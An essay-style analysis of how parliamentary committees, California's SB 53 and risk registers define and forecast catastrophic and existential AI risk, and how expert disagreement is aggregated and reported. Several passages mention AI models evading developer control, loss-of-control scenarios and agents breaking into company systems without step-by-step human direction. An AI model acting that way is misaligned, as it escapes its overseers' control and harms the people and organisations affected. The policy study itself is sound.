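Some reports separate catastrophic from existential risk, partly because the evidence for them is so different. A witness who warns of an AI-assisted cyber attack can point to earlier cyber attacks, while one who warns of extinction can offer only arguments and comparisons. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee separated the two in its 2024 report on language models, which described existential risk as "posing a global threat to human life". This description leaves out a permanent dictatorship that everyone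 survives, which philosophers usually count as existential. The Delphi researchers didn't separate the terms, and put a threat to humanity's existence in the same top level as a million deaths.

### The five bands in the Lords report

The Lords committee used five bands to describe how bad a security risk from language models might be:

| Level | Cost to the economy | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
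| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The bands come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023*, which compares emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations. They score it on seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment, and combine the scores into one. The table's three columns, which the government labels as examples, cover only two of those dimensions, human welfare and economic damage.

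According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials raised the failure of water infrastructure to the top level, "catastrophic", because it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

The scores also mainly reflect harm to the UK. In 2023 officials rated a nuclear miscalculation that didn't involve the UK "significant", one level below a failure of the national electricity network, presumably because most of the deaths would be in other countries.

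The Lords committee said that it used the bands approximately, and its threshold for catastrophe was not quite consistent. In paragraph 130, it set the threshold at over 1,000 fatalities, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in financial damage. In its conclusion ten paragraphs later, it wrote of thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. An attack that killed 1,500 people and caused £3 billion in damage would be catastrophic under the first wording but not the second.

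### Why existential risk is not in the table

The committee noted that the table didn't cover existential risk but gave no reason for the omission. The table's top band has no upper limit, so extinction would technically fit. The likely reasons come from the committee's later discussion and from how the register works.

One difficulty is the scale of existential risk, which the committee compared with a nuclear war killing 2 to 5 billion people and a biological disaster killing more than 7 billion. Each fatality band's upper limit is five times the last, rising from 8 to 40, 200 and 1,000. At that rate, it would take about ten more bands to reach the whole human population. A single band for everything from 1,001 deaths to extinction would be of little use to a planner.

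The register also covers only the next two years for malicious risks and the next five for others, and the committee thought existential risk very unlikely within a decade. Officials would probably have discarded an existential scenario before scoring it. Its absence from the table is therefore not evidence of how seriously anyone should take the risk over a longer period.

### California's threshold

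California's legislature needed a number because its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, puts legal duties on developers. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with either of two results. One is that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

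- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Summaries of the law often leave out part of this definition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries, so a reader would wrongly exclude a chemical attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 500. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three kinds of behaviour as alternatives to the death and damage thresholds. On that reading, a model that evaded its developer's control would meet the definition even if nobody could get hurt.

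The threshold is much lower than the British one, but it serves a different purpose. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These duties are fairly light, so it makes sense to apply them well before a disaster becomes a national emergency.

CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 and ordered an expert report. The working group that wrote it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the newsletter *AISN 63 California's SB 53 passes the legislature*. In the opening findings of SB 53, legislators cite the group's report and testimony from their own hearings as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks.

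Those findings don't explain the choice of 50 people. An early committee analysis by the California State Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later one, written after amendments, gives it as more than 50. The witnesses and experts may have persuaded legislators that they needed a category for catastrophe, but the threshold seems to have come from drafting and negotiation.

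In a definition of catastrophic risk, the required likelihood of harm can matter as much as the number of deaths. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An activity with a 2% chance of killing thousands of people could well pose a foreseeable and material risk, but the deaths would not be a probable consequence of it.

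### One event under each definition

Suppose a single incident involving a frontier model kills 300 people and destroys property worth £2 billion. In the table, the deaths occur in whichever country the definition concerns. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* describes a report on AI risks to Australia that provides another scale for comparison.

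| Definition | Where "catastrophic" begins | The event |
|---|---|---|
| Lords committee | Over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds | "Significant" |
| California | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Catastrophic if the model behaved in one of the three ways |
| Report on Australia | Over 1,000 deaths a year or $20 billion | "Severe" |
| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | "Severe" |

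The same event counts as catastrophic only under California's definition, and even there it depends on the cause. It would qualify if terrorists had made a chemical weapon with expert-level help from the model, or if the model had attacked a power network on its own. It probably wouldn't qualify if a hacker had directed the model at each step of the attack, because a person was supervising. It probably wouldn't qualify either if the model had been running the power network and failed. But the Lords committee listed this kind of infrastructure failure among its most plausible routes to catastrophe, alongside biological or chemical weapons and destructive cyber tools.

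The classification also depends on the period over which officials count deaths. The Australian scale uses deaths per year, so twelve incidents in one year that each killed 90 people would together count as catastrophic. In the Lords table, each would be only "moderate". The Australian threshold is also a larger share of the population, since Australia has about two-fifths as many people as the UK.

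The experts who used the Australian scale disagreed about how to rate the danger of bad actors using AI to gain dangerous capabilities. Their overall assessment was "severe", but 42% of them called it "catastrophic". Because the scale had numbers, a reader can see that the experts disagreed about roughly how many people might die.

### The Australian Senate's use of the word

A select committee of the Australian Senate (2024) wrote a four-paragraph section with "catastrophic risks of AI" in its heading, but gave no threshold for what counts as catastrophic. The committee's terms of reference named bias, discrimination, error, threats to democracy and environmental damage, but not catastrophe.

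The word "catastrophic" in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* came from outside the committee. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, Australia and other governments had signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, quoted the phrase in its submission, and the committee quoted it from there. The committee's own view was that preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" was a key consideration for regulation.

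*Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024), a trade magazine article, changes the phrase to "catastrophic harm" and presents it as the view of a parliamentary inquiry. The committee hadn't contradicted the declaration, but it also hadn't weighed evidence and concluded that catastrophe was possible. Nor did it use those four paragraphs to cite Soroush Pour, who runs the AI company Harmony Intelligence and had testified to it directly. According to a press release on Medianet, he warned at a hearing that outcomes "could be catastrophic" if the government failed to act.

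A statement that uses "catastrophic" without a numerical threshold is easier for many governments to sign, and it avoids false precision about something nobody can measure. It can also cover harms that death counts and financial losses don't capture, such as the permanent loss of free elections. But without a threshold, nobody can determine whether an event with 300 deaths qualifies, or show later that a warning was wrong.

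### Unlikely within three years, with no warning signs

The Lords committee concluded in early 2024 that catastrophic risks were not likely within three years, though it couldn't rule them out as models improved and open ones spread. It based this on "the majority of our evidence", for which the footnote cites two questions from a hearing and five written submissions. Three of the submissions came from the AI developers OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and the other two came from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government's science department. The academy's submission is particularly useful because the companies had an interest in the answer.

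The committee said there were no warning indicators for a rapid escalation towards catastrophe. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had explained that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but had not yet spelled out those of the worst AI risks. OpenAI told the committee that scientific measurement of these risks was "still nascent".

Two other witnesses compared AI with older industries. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find faults quickly. When a bug disrupted UK air traffic control in 2014, for example, engineers found it within 45 minutes. He didn't think this kind of analysis was possible yet for language models. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is,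 and that developers of language models could not do the same.

The two conclusions are compatible, because the committee could reasonably think that the models of 2024 lacked the necessary abilities. But without indicators, officials would have had trouble noticing when models gained them. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to make it an immediate priority to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and their warning signs.

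The three years end in early 2027. If no catastrophe happens by then, that will only weakly support the forecast, because even with a 10% risk there would be no catastrophe nine times out of ten.

### Official assessments in 2026

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* in July 2026. Officials still use five levels of impact for "acute" risks, which are sudden emergencies. They class AI as a "chronic" risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, because they expect it to erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses a separate method, so AI as a whole is not rated on the five-level scale.

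AI affects the scores of other risks. Officials note that it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials gave a destructive cyber attack on water infrastructure a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. The government prepares mainly for consequences that many emergencies share. This is sensible for a hospital, which needs beds and water in any emergency, but it is less useful for preventing an AI disaster.

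In February an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Replying for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that AI was already a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say how likely or severe officials thought those scenarios were. A month earlier, the AI minister had told Parliament only that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

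The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee in April. Its Department of Home Affairs thought AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape" existing national security risks and might create new ones. The Lords had drawn a similar distinction between existing and new risks two years earlier. None of these 2026 statements gives a probability of catastrophe from AI or rules it out.

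### One disaster or many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, a division that resembles the one between acute and chronic risks. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

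Suppose AI has led to deepfakes that destroy people's trust in official announcements, layoffs that cut tax revenue, and constant cyber attacks that exhaust hospitals. A moderately dangerous virus then arrives, and the government can't pay for enough nurses or persuade people to take a vaccine. If society collapsed, AI would have contributed a great deal, even though none of the earlier harms was catastrophic by itself and the virus had nothing to do with AI.

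Thresholds based on single incidents miss harm that is spread across many incidents. If AI contributed to 100 separate incidents in California that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else, 4,000 people would die, but no single incident would reach the law's threshold for deaths.

The Lords report also shows that the two types are hard to separate. In the committee's basic scenario for existential risk, people gradually build very capable AI into important systems and then lose control, so the risk is accumulative at first even if the end is sudden. The committee placed declining human agency, economic displacement and growing concentrations of power elsewhere in the chapter, under societal risks, but in Kasirzadeh's view such harms could be early stages of an existential risk.

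One weakness of the accumulative account is that almost any social problem could contribute to a future collapse. If everything from biased hiring to online fraud is an existential risk, people can no longer use the term to set priorities. Societies have also recovered from several crises at once, and a collapse is existential only if humanity never recovers. The account is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how AI could lead to catastrophe than of how it could lead to extinction. But the decisive account depends on an AI system capable enough to overcome all human resistance, and nobody has observed one.

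The choice affects what governments monitor. Officials worried about a decisive event would concentrate on the few most capable models, while those worried about accumulating harms would need to add them up across many ordinary systems and watch whether institutions were losing the ability to cope.

### Attention to present harms

Several contributors told the Lords committee that concern about existential risk was distracting people from smaller but more immediate dangers. The committee's footnote cites one witness and a submission from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has a financial interest in light regulation. Researchers who study discrimination make the same complaint without having that interest. A second footnote cites a company for the related complaint that concern about existential risk distracts from opportunities.

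The complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms could be about public concern or about how governments spend their time and money. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public concern in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence that reading such headlines doesn't reduce concern about immediate harms, but it doesn't show what happens over several years or how a government department with few staff divides its time between the two problems.

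The Australian Senate committee's report had a heading on catastrophic risks, but most of its recommendations addressed present harms. Six of the thirteen were about workers and creative professionals, and two more concerned automated decisions. The committee also recommended treating general-purpose models as high-risk, mainly because of concerns about transparency, market power, privacy and copyright.

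The Lords committee's criticism of the UK government's focus on extreme risks supports the complaint more strongly, because it concerns a government's actual priorities. But the committee wanted the government to pay more attention to commercial opportunities as well as near-term risks, so it was only partly defending people whom AI already harms.

The usual reply is that governments can deal with both. GAP's *Safe and responsible AI*, a page about an earlier submission from Good Ancestors, called on the Australian government to acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks and also to address misinformation and biased algorithms. Some measures serve both purposes. An employee with legal protection can report a discriminatory system or a dangerous one. An incident-reporting scheme can also cover both if legislators write it broadly enough, but California's reporting duty covers only critical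 safety incidents.

The reply is weaker when the two kinds of work need different specialists. Someone who can test whether a model would help make a biological weapon may know nothing about discrimination law. The Australian government has given its new AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and help regulators keep existing laws up to date. How the institute divides its staff between these tasks will show more directly than a survey whether one crowds out the other.

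## How divided testimony becomes one judgement

When witnesses disagree about a forecast, a committee can publish the disagreement or settle on its own answer. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave an answer about whether AI could end humanity that was much more definite than its witnesses' testimony. It considered existential risks "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade.

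### From the evidence to the verdict

The committee discussed existential risk in paragraphs 149 to 155 of its report on language models. It called the threat "highly disputed" and noted that no existing system could pose it. The main evidence it cited was:

- Phil Blunsom of Cohere did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models".
- Stuart Russell said language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, and he couldn't say with any certainty that solving such problems would take more than 20 years.
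- In some surveys, people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Others thought it unlikely.
- Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those that existential risk would require.
- Owen Larter of Microsoft expected AI safety to mature further in the coming years.

In paragraph 154, the committee concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It introduced the ten-year forecast with "it seems highly likely", but dropped "it seems" in the formal conclusion one paragraph later. In the report's summary, it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". The wording became firmer at each step, although the evidence was the same. A minister who read only the summary would not have learned that the experts disagreed.

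### Which testimony supports which phrase

The three-year forecast has good support. Blunsom, Russell and the Oxford researchers all thought the language models of 2023 were far from able to pose an existential threat. Even the most worried people mentioned at the hearing allowed more than three years. Russell said some of his colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to work out what to do, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript.

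The ten-year forecast has much less support, because none of the cited witnesses gave a probability for that period. Blunsom was answering a question about language models, but the committee's conclusion about existential risk was not limited to them. The committee also left out the end of his sentence. He saw no strong risk that would require a national response on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change, which is a judgement about priorities rather than timing.

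Russell's remark that he couldn't rule out a breakthrough within 20 years is compatible with almost any forecast for the first ten. Just before that, he had mentioned colleagues' five-year estimate and said that researchers were making "rapid progress" on the missing abilities. The committee also left out both of these points, which count against the ten-year forecast, though he added that he was a little more conservative than those colleagues.

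The survey figure may be the best support. If an existential disaster requires human-level AI, the disaster can't be more likely than the AI. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035 should therefore think it at least 90% likely that no such disaster happens by then. This would fit the words "highly likely", but the committee didn't say whether it reasoned this way.

The hearing's format made a precise answer unlikely. The chair asked only two of the four witnesses on the panel for "a simple answer" on whether language models posed limited or existential risk, and did not ask either of them for a probability.

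### The probability yardstick

UK intelligence analysts use "remote chance", "highly likely" and "almost certain" as technical terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the probability yardstick, a list of seven phrases with approximate numerical ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
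| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use phrases because an exact figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than they have. The ranges ensure that the reader and the analyst understand each phrase the same way. Because the ranges have gaps between them, an analyst who estimates a 7% chance has to decide whether "remote chance" or "highly unlikely" is closer.

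The yardstick was available to the committee. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed the original in the early 2000s. But the committee's chapter on risk neither mentions the yardstick nor defines the phrases. The committee borrowed the National Risk Register's severity bands "to help describe impacts" and did not adopt the register's method for likelihood. That method uses the yardstick for malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

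If the yardstick's ranges apply, the committee contradicted itself. A disaster that is "highly likely" not to happen within a decade has roughly a 10% to 20% chance of happening in that time. But a "remote chance" is at most about 5%, and the committee gave no time limit for it. The chance that something ever happens can't be lower than the chance that it happens in the next ten years.

The contradiction disappears if the committee was using ordinary English, in which "highly likely" could mean 99%. That reading also fits better with "exaggerated", because a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would be an emergency, equivalent to 800 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Even a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is a lot for a risk that the committee didn't want to distract the government. Readers can't tell whether the committee had 10% or 1%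 in mind.

Intelligence analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. It is separate from the probability. An analyst might have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 50% estimate for a coup in a country with few reliable sources. The committee could have called its ten-year forecast "highly likely, with low confidence".

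The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* tell analysts to explain any probability wording that isn't on the yardstick, and to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgement. Russell's five-year remark would probably have counted as such information. These standards don't bind parliamentary committees, but a committee that uses the same vocabulary could follow them with little extra work.

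### What happened to the missing abilities

Russell thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. But a robot may have to send its motors a thousand commands a second, so looking 70 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People manage by planning in layers. They decide to attend a meeting, then work out how to get there, and only much later choose which foot to move. Russell said AI researchers didn't really know how to reproduce this.

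Software agents have since become much better at long tasks. By February 2026, they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer work. By the end of the year, the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's agents had also broken into parts of two companies' systems without anyone directing each step.

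This is real progress on the ability Russell described, at least on computers. An agent that writes a plan in words and then works through it is planning in layers. Controlling a robot in an unfamiliar building is harder, but a system may be able to do a lot of damage without a body.

The ten-year forecast therefore needs a new argument. The committee had relied heavily on what systems couldn't do, and it didn't specify which new abilities would change its conclusion. It wrote instead that it hoped concerns about existential risk would decline. Better planning alone doesn't make extinction likely, because a system would also need a reason to act against people and a way to overcome everyone trying to stop it.

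### Three experts and three averages

Suppose a committee avoids vague phrases by asking three experts for the probability of a catastrophe within ten years. Two say 1% and the third says 50%. The committee still has to choose how to combine the three estimates.

The median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is the sum divided by three, about 17%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, works like this:

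1. Convert each probability to odds by dividing it by one minus itself. A probability of 1% becomes 1/99, and 50% becomes 1.
2. Multiply the odds together: 1/99 × 1/99 × 1 = 1/9,801.
3. Take the cube root, because there are three experts. The result is about 1/21.4.
4. Convert the odds back to a probability: 1 ÷ (1 + 21.4), or about 4.5%.

The last column of the table shows what happens if one of the two sceptics lowers their estimate from 1% to one in a million.

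| Method | Result | Phrase on the yardstick | Result with the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | Remote chance | 1% |
| Mean | About 17% | Highly unlikely | About 17% |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 4.5% | Remote chance | About 0.2% |

Averaging the same three experts' estimates can therefore support either "remote chance" or "highly likely not", the two phrases that conflict in the Lords report. Nothing suggests that the committee calculated an average.

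#### Which average to use

The mean makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on an online forum, makes this case and also points out that a single unreliable expert can have an enormous effect on the geometric method by giving a tiny number. An expert who answers exactly zero makes the result zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

A commenter on the post gave the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket look well worth buying. Other commenters reported that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median and the geometric method had both predicted events better than the mean. That test required questions with answers people could check, so nobody can run it on forecasts of extinction.

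Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that taking the mean of experts' estimates can be a fair way to give everyone a say but isn't a reliable way to combine what they know. If the experts share the same information, the geometric method is suitable. If each has private evidence, the committee should combine the evidence itself, and the result can fall outside the range of their estimates. For example, suppose two people start at 50% and separately find evidence that lowers each estimate to 25%. Each person's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so together it favours "no" by nine to one, which gives a combined probability of 10%.

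Because witnesses on AI mostly read the same published research, there is reason to favour the geometric method for combining their estimates. If a company scientist has seen unpublished test results, however, a committee would learn more by asking about those results than by averaging the scientist's estimate with the others.

#### A survey with two headline figures

The choice of average can greatly change a committee's impression of what researchers think. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 655 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, and a witness could accurately quote either figure without the other. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks used means for its headline probabilities of catastrophe, so a minority of very worried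 experts could raise them considerably.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Another group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause this outcome at any time. A third group considered only cases where people couldn't control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. One person couldn't consistently give both of these answers, because a disaster from uncontrolled AI is one of the disasters that AI could cause. Mentioning a specific route to disaster may have made it easier to imagine.

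### When the reasons and the conclusion disagree

Committees can run into a similar problem even when witnesses answer only yes or no. Suppose a committee asks three witnesses whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. The witnesses agree that this will happen only if a dangerous capability arrives and the safeguards against it fail.

| | Will the capability arrive? | Would safeguards fail? | Will there be a catastrophe? |
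|---|---|---|---|
| Witness A | Yes | No | No |
| Witness B | No | Yes | No |
| Witness C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three witnesses accept each premise, but two also reject the conclusion that follows from both premises. The majority's position is therefore inconsistent, even though each witness's is consistent. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

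List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, treats all members equally, and settles each question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question.

A group can vote on the premises and work out the conclusion from them, which here gives "yes", or it can vote only on the conclusion, which gives "no". List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes the same problem in an expert committee on global warming. Most members accept that emissions are above a critical threshold, and most accept that emissions above that threshold would cause significant warming, but most don't expect significant warming.

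A parliamentary committee can reach a conclusion that most of its witnesses reject, even without holding a vote. It may hear about capabilities in one session and safeguards in another, write that "most of our evidence" supported each worrying premise, and then combine the premises, even though most witnesses don't accept both. If it instead asks witnesses only for their overall views, it may publish a reassuring conclusion in a report whose chapters support a worrying one.

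Using probabilities reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Suppose A gives the capability a 90% chance of arriving and the safeguards a 10% chance of failing if it arrives. B gives 10% and 90%, and C gives 90% for both. The resulting chances of catastrophe are 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 33%. But if the committee averages the answers to each premise first, it gets about 63% for both, and the product is 40%. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops this premise-based approach for probabilities.

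Starting with the premises is probably better when different witnesses understand different parts of the problem. An engineer may know a lot about future capabilities but very little about how regulators respond to accidents, so the committee can give her answer more weight on the first premise than on the second. Starting there also helps readers update the conclusion. The Lords committee had already found that the safeguards on most models were "not robust", so its reassuring verdict depended mostly on the capability premise, which has changed most since.

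Voting only on the conclusion lets a group act even when its members disagree about the reasons. List describes a legislature in which everyone wants to protect a natural habitat, but no proposed statement of the reasons wins a majority. The members can still vote to protect the habitat. Similarly, a committee might agree that companies should report serious incidents without agreeing on why AI is dangerous.

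### Four ways to report the disagreement

A committee that wants to report the disagreement has several options besides a single verdict, and it can use more than one:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | "A catastrophe is highly unlikely within a decade." | Hides the disagreement |
| Attributed positions | "Blunsom saw no strong risk, but Russell was less sure." | Leaves readers to weigh the witnesses |
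| Stated range | "Estimates ran from 1% to 50%." | Doesn't show where most estimates lie |
| Minority report | Members who disagree publish their own conclusion and reasons. | Represents members, not necessarily witnesses |

The Lords committee attributed positions to witnesses in paragraphs 151 to 153 and gave a single verdict in paragraph 155. This combination is sensible, but its value depends on quoting the positions fully, which the committee didn't do with Blunsom's or Russell's.

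Philosophers have a formal version of the stated range, called imprecise probability, in which the group keeps a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. *Opinion Pooling* surveys it alongside the different kinds of average. A range shows how uncertain the group is, but a few people with extreme views can make it too wide to be much use to a government. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, considers it effectively zero. A range that included both views would run from about 0% to 99%.

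A committee can report a narrower range, but it has to choose whose estimates to include. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites two estimates of human extinction by 2100. Metaculus users gave a mean of 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated about one in six in 2020, with AI contributing about ten points. A committee that used only these two estimates would report a range of 3% to 10% for AI, which would exclude both Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates.

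A minority report can explain a disagreement in more depth, because the dissenters write it themselves. It is most useful when they reject the question or the premises, because an average can't show that kind of objection. But publishing a split may make it easier for a government to ignore the committee's recommendations.

#### How the Safety Report words disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* mostly describes groups of experts without naming them. The *Interim Report* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious" and warned that expert opinion could not replace research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described three groups. One thinks loss of control is implausible, another expects it, and the third gives it a modest likelihood but thinks it is serious enough to deserve attention.

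This wording keeps minority views in the text but doesn't show how many experts hold each view. It would be equally true if 90% of experts found loss of control implausible or if 90% expected it. Readers comparing successive editions also couldn't tell from it whether opinion had changed.

The writers did report "broad consensus" that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, in a statement that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes. The Lords committee had heard much the same a year earlier, with general agreement about existing systems and disagreement about later ones. Unlike the writers, the committee went on to give its own verdict for the decade.

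In the Singapore document, contributors agreed on priorities for safety research, including research on loss of control, but acknowledged that experts had no consensus on how likely loss of control was.

### The case for consensus and the case for showing the split

The best reason to give a single judgement is that governments have to act. A minister who reads only that some experts are worried and others aren't will have to weigh the evidence alone, without having heard it. The 2026 Safety Report describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. A committee that has spent months on the subject is well placed to help. People can also hold the committee to a clear judgement, because it can turn out to be wrong in a way that a list of opinions can't.

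Showing the split can also mislead. If 40 witnesses agree and one doesn't, a report that gives each side a paragraph makes a fringe view look like half the field. Experts may also disagree partly because some know less about the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a survey in which experts' disagreement was partly linked to how familiar they were with the main arguments about AI safety. It is unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read those arguments.

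But reports have more reason to show the split when experts fall into opposing camps. The same survey found one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. An average of the two describes a position that hardly anyone holds. Readers who see only the average also can't tell that the most useful next question is what evidence would change either camp's mind.

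Disagreement between experts matters most when even a small chance of disaster would justify action. If three experts estimate that chance at 1%, 1% and 50%, the government should want to know why the third is so worried. A report that gives only the median, 1%, would hide the disagreement. The other two experts may have a good answer to the third's concern, but the government can't judge that answer without knowing about the concern.

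A committee may not need to settle on a number if every plausible estimate supports the same action. The Lords committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish the warning signs of a catastrophe, which is worth doing whether the chance is 1% or 17%. However, the committee's instruction that existential risk "must not distract" the government from other priorities depends on the chance being small. In the Lords debate in which Kamall spoke, Lord Strasburger praised the report but said he was "deeply worried" about the risks from the speed of AI development.

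The committee's single verdict on the three-year forecast was reasonable because the witnesses broadly agreed. It should have reported that they disagreed about the ten-year forecast and that none of them had given a probability for it. It could then have added its own numerical estimate, with low confidence, and explained which new abilities would make it reconsider.

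## What the reports leave out

A committee's report usually shows some sign of disagreement among witnesses, but a reader can find the risks it omits only by comparing the report with a longer list. Critics of the US Senate's roadmap had their own list. Migineishvili and colleagues used an existing one, the MIT AI Risk Repository, in their July 2026 study of US state reports on AI.

### Scoring the 18 state reports

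The researchers searched for the reports with 64 queries, each combining one of eight names for a branch of state government, one of two terms for AI and one of four terms for a committee. They tried these on Google for each of the 50 states, looked through the top ten results, and stopped once they found a committee that the legislature or the executive had created. They found one in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. The reports ranged from 5 to 100 pages. Vermont's was from 2020, and most of the others were from 2023 or 2024.

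The researchers wrote a codebook after reading seven randomly chosen reports. At least two people read each one and drafted codes separately before the team agreed on a single set. One author then applied the codes to all 18 reports and showed the others the results. This is a weaker check than having two people code every report separately.

They also scored how thoroughly each report covered AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health, education and agriculture. A report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. Added across all the reports, the scores for each area could reach 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

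Benefits scored higher overall, by more than chance could plausibly explain. But Migineishvili and colleagues also found that states tended to describe risks in general terms instead of sector by sector, so the method probably exaggerates the difference. A report with a long section on biased algorithms could score 0 for risks in health if it never mentioned hospitals.

### Which risks were missing

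For the comparison with the repository, the researchers counted only explicit mentions of a risk, challenge or concern. They counted "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" but not "data privacy is important." One researcher then matched each risk to the repository's 24 headings, consulting the others when necessary. A report counted as covering a risk even if it mentioned it only once and briefly.

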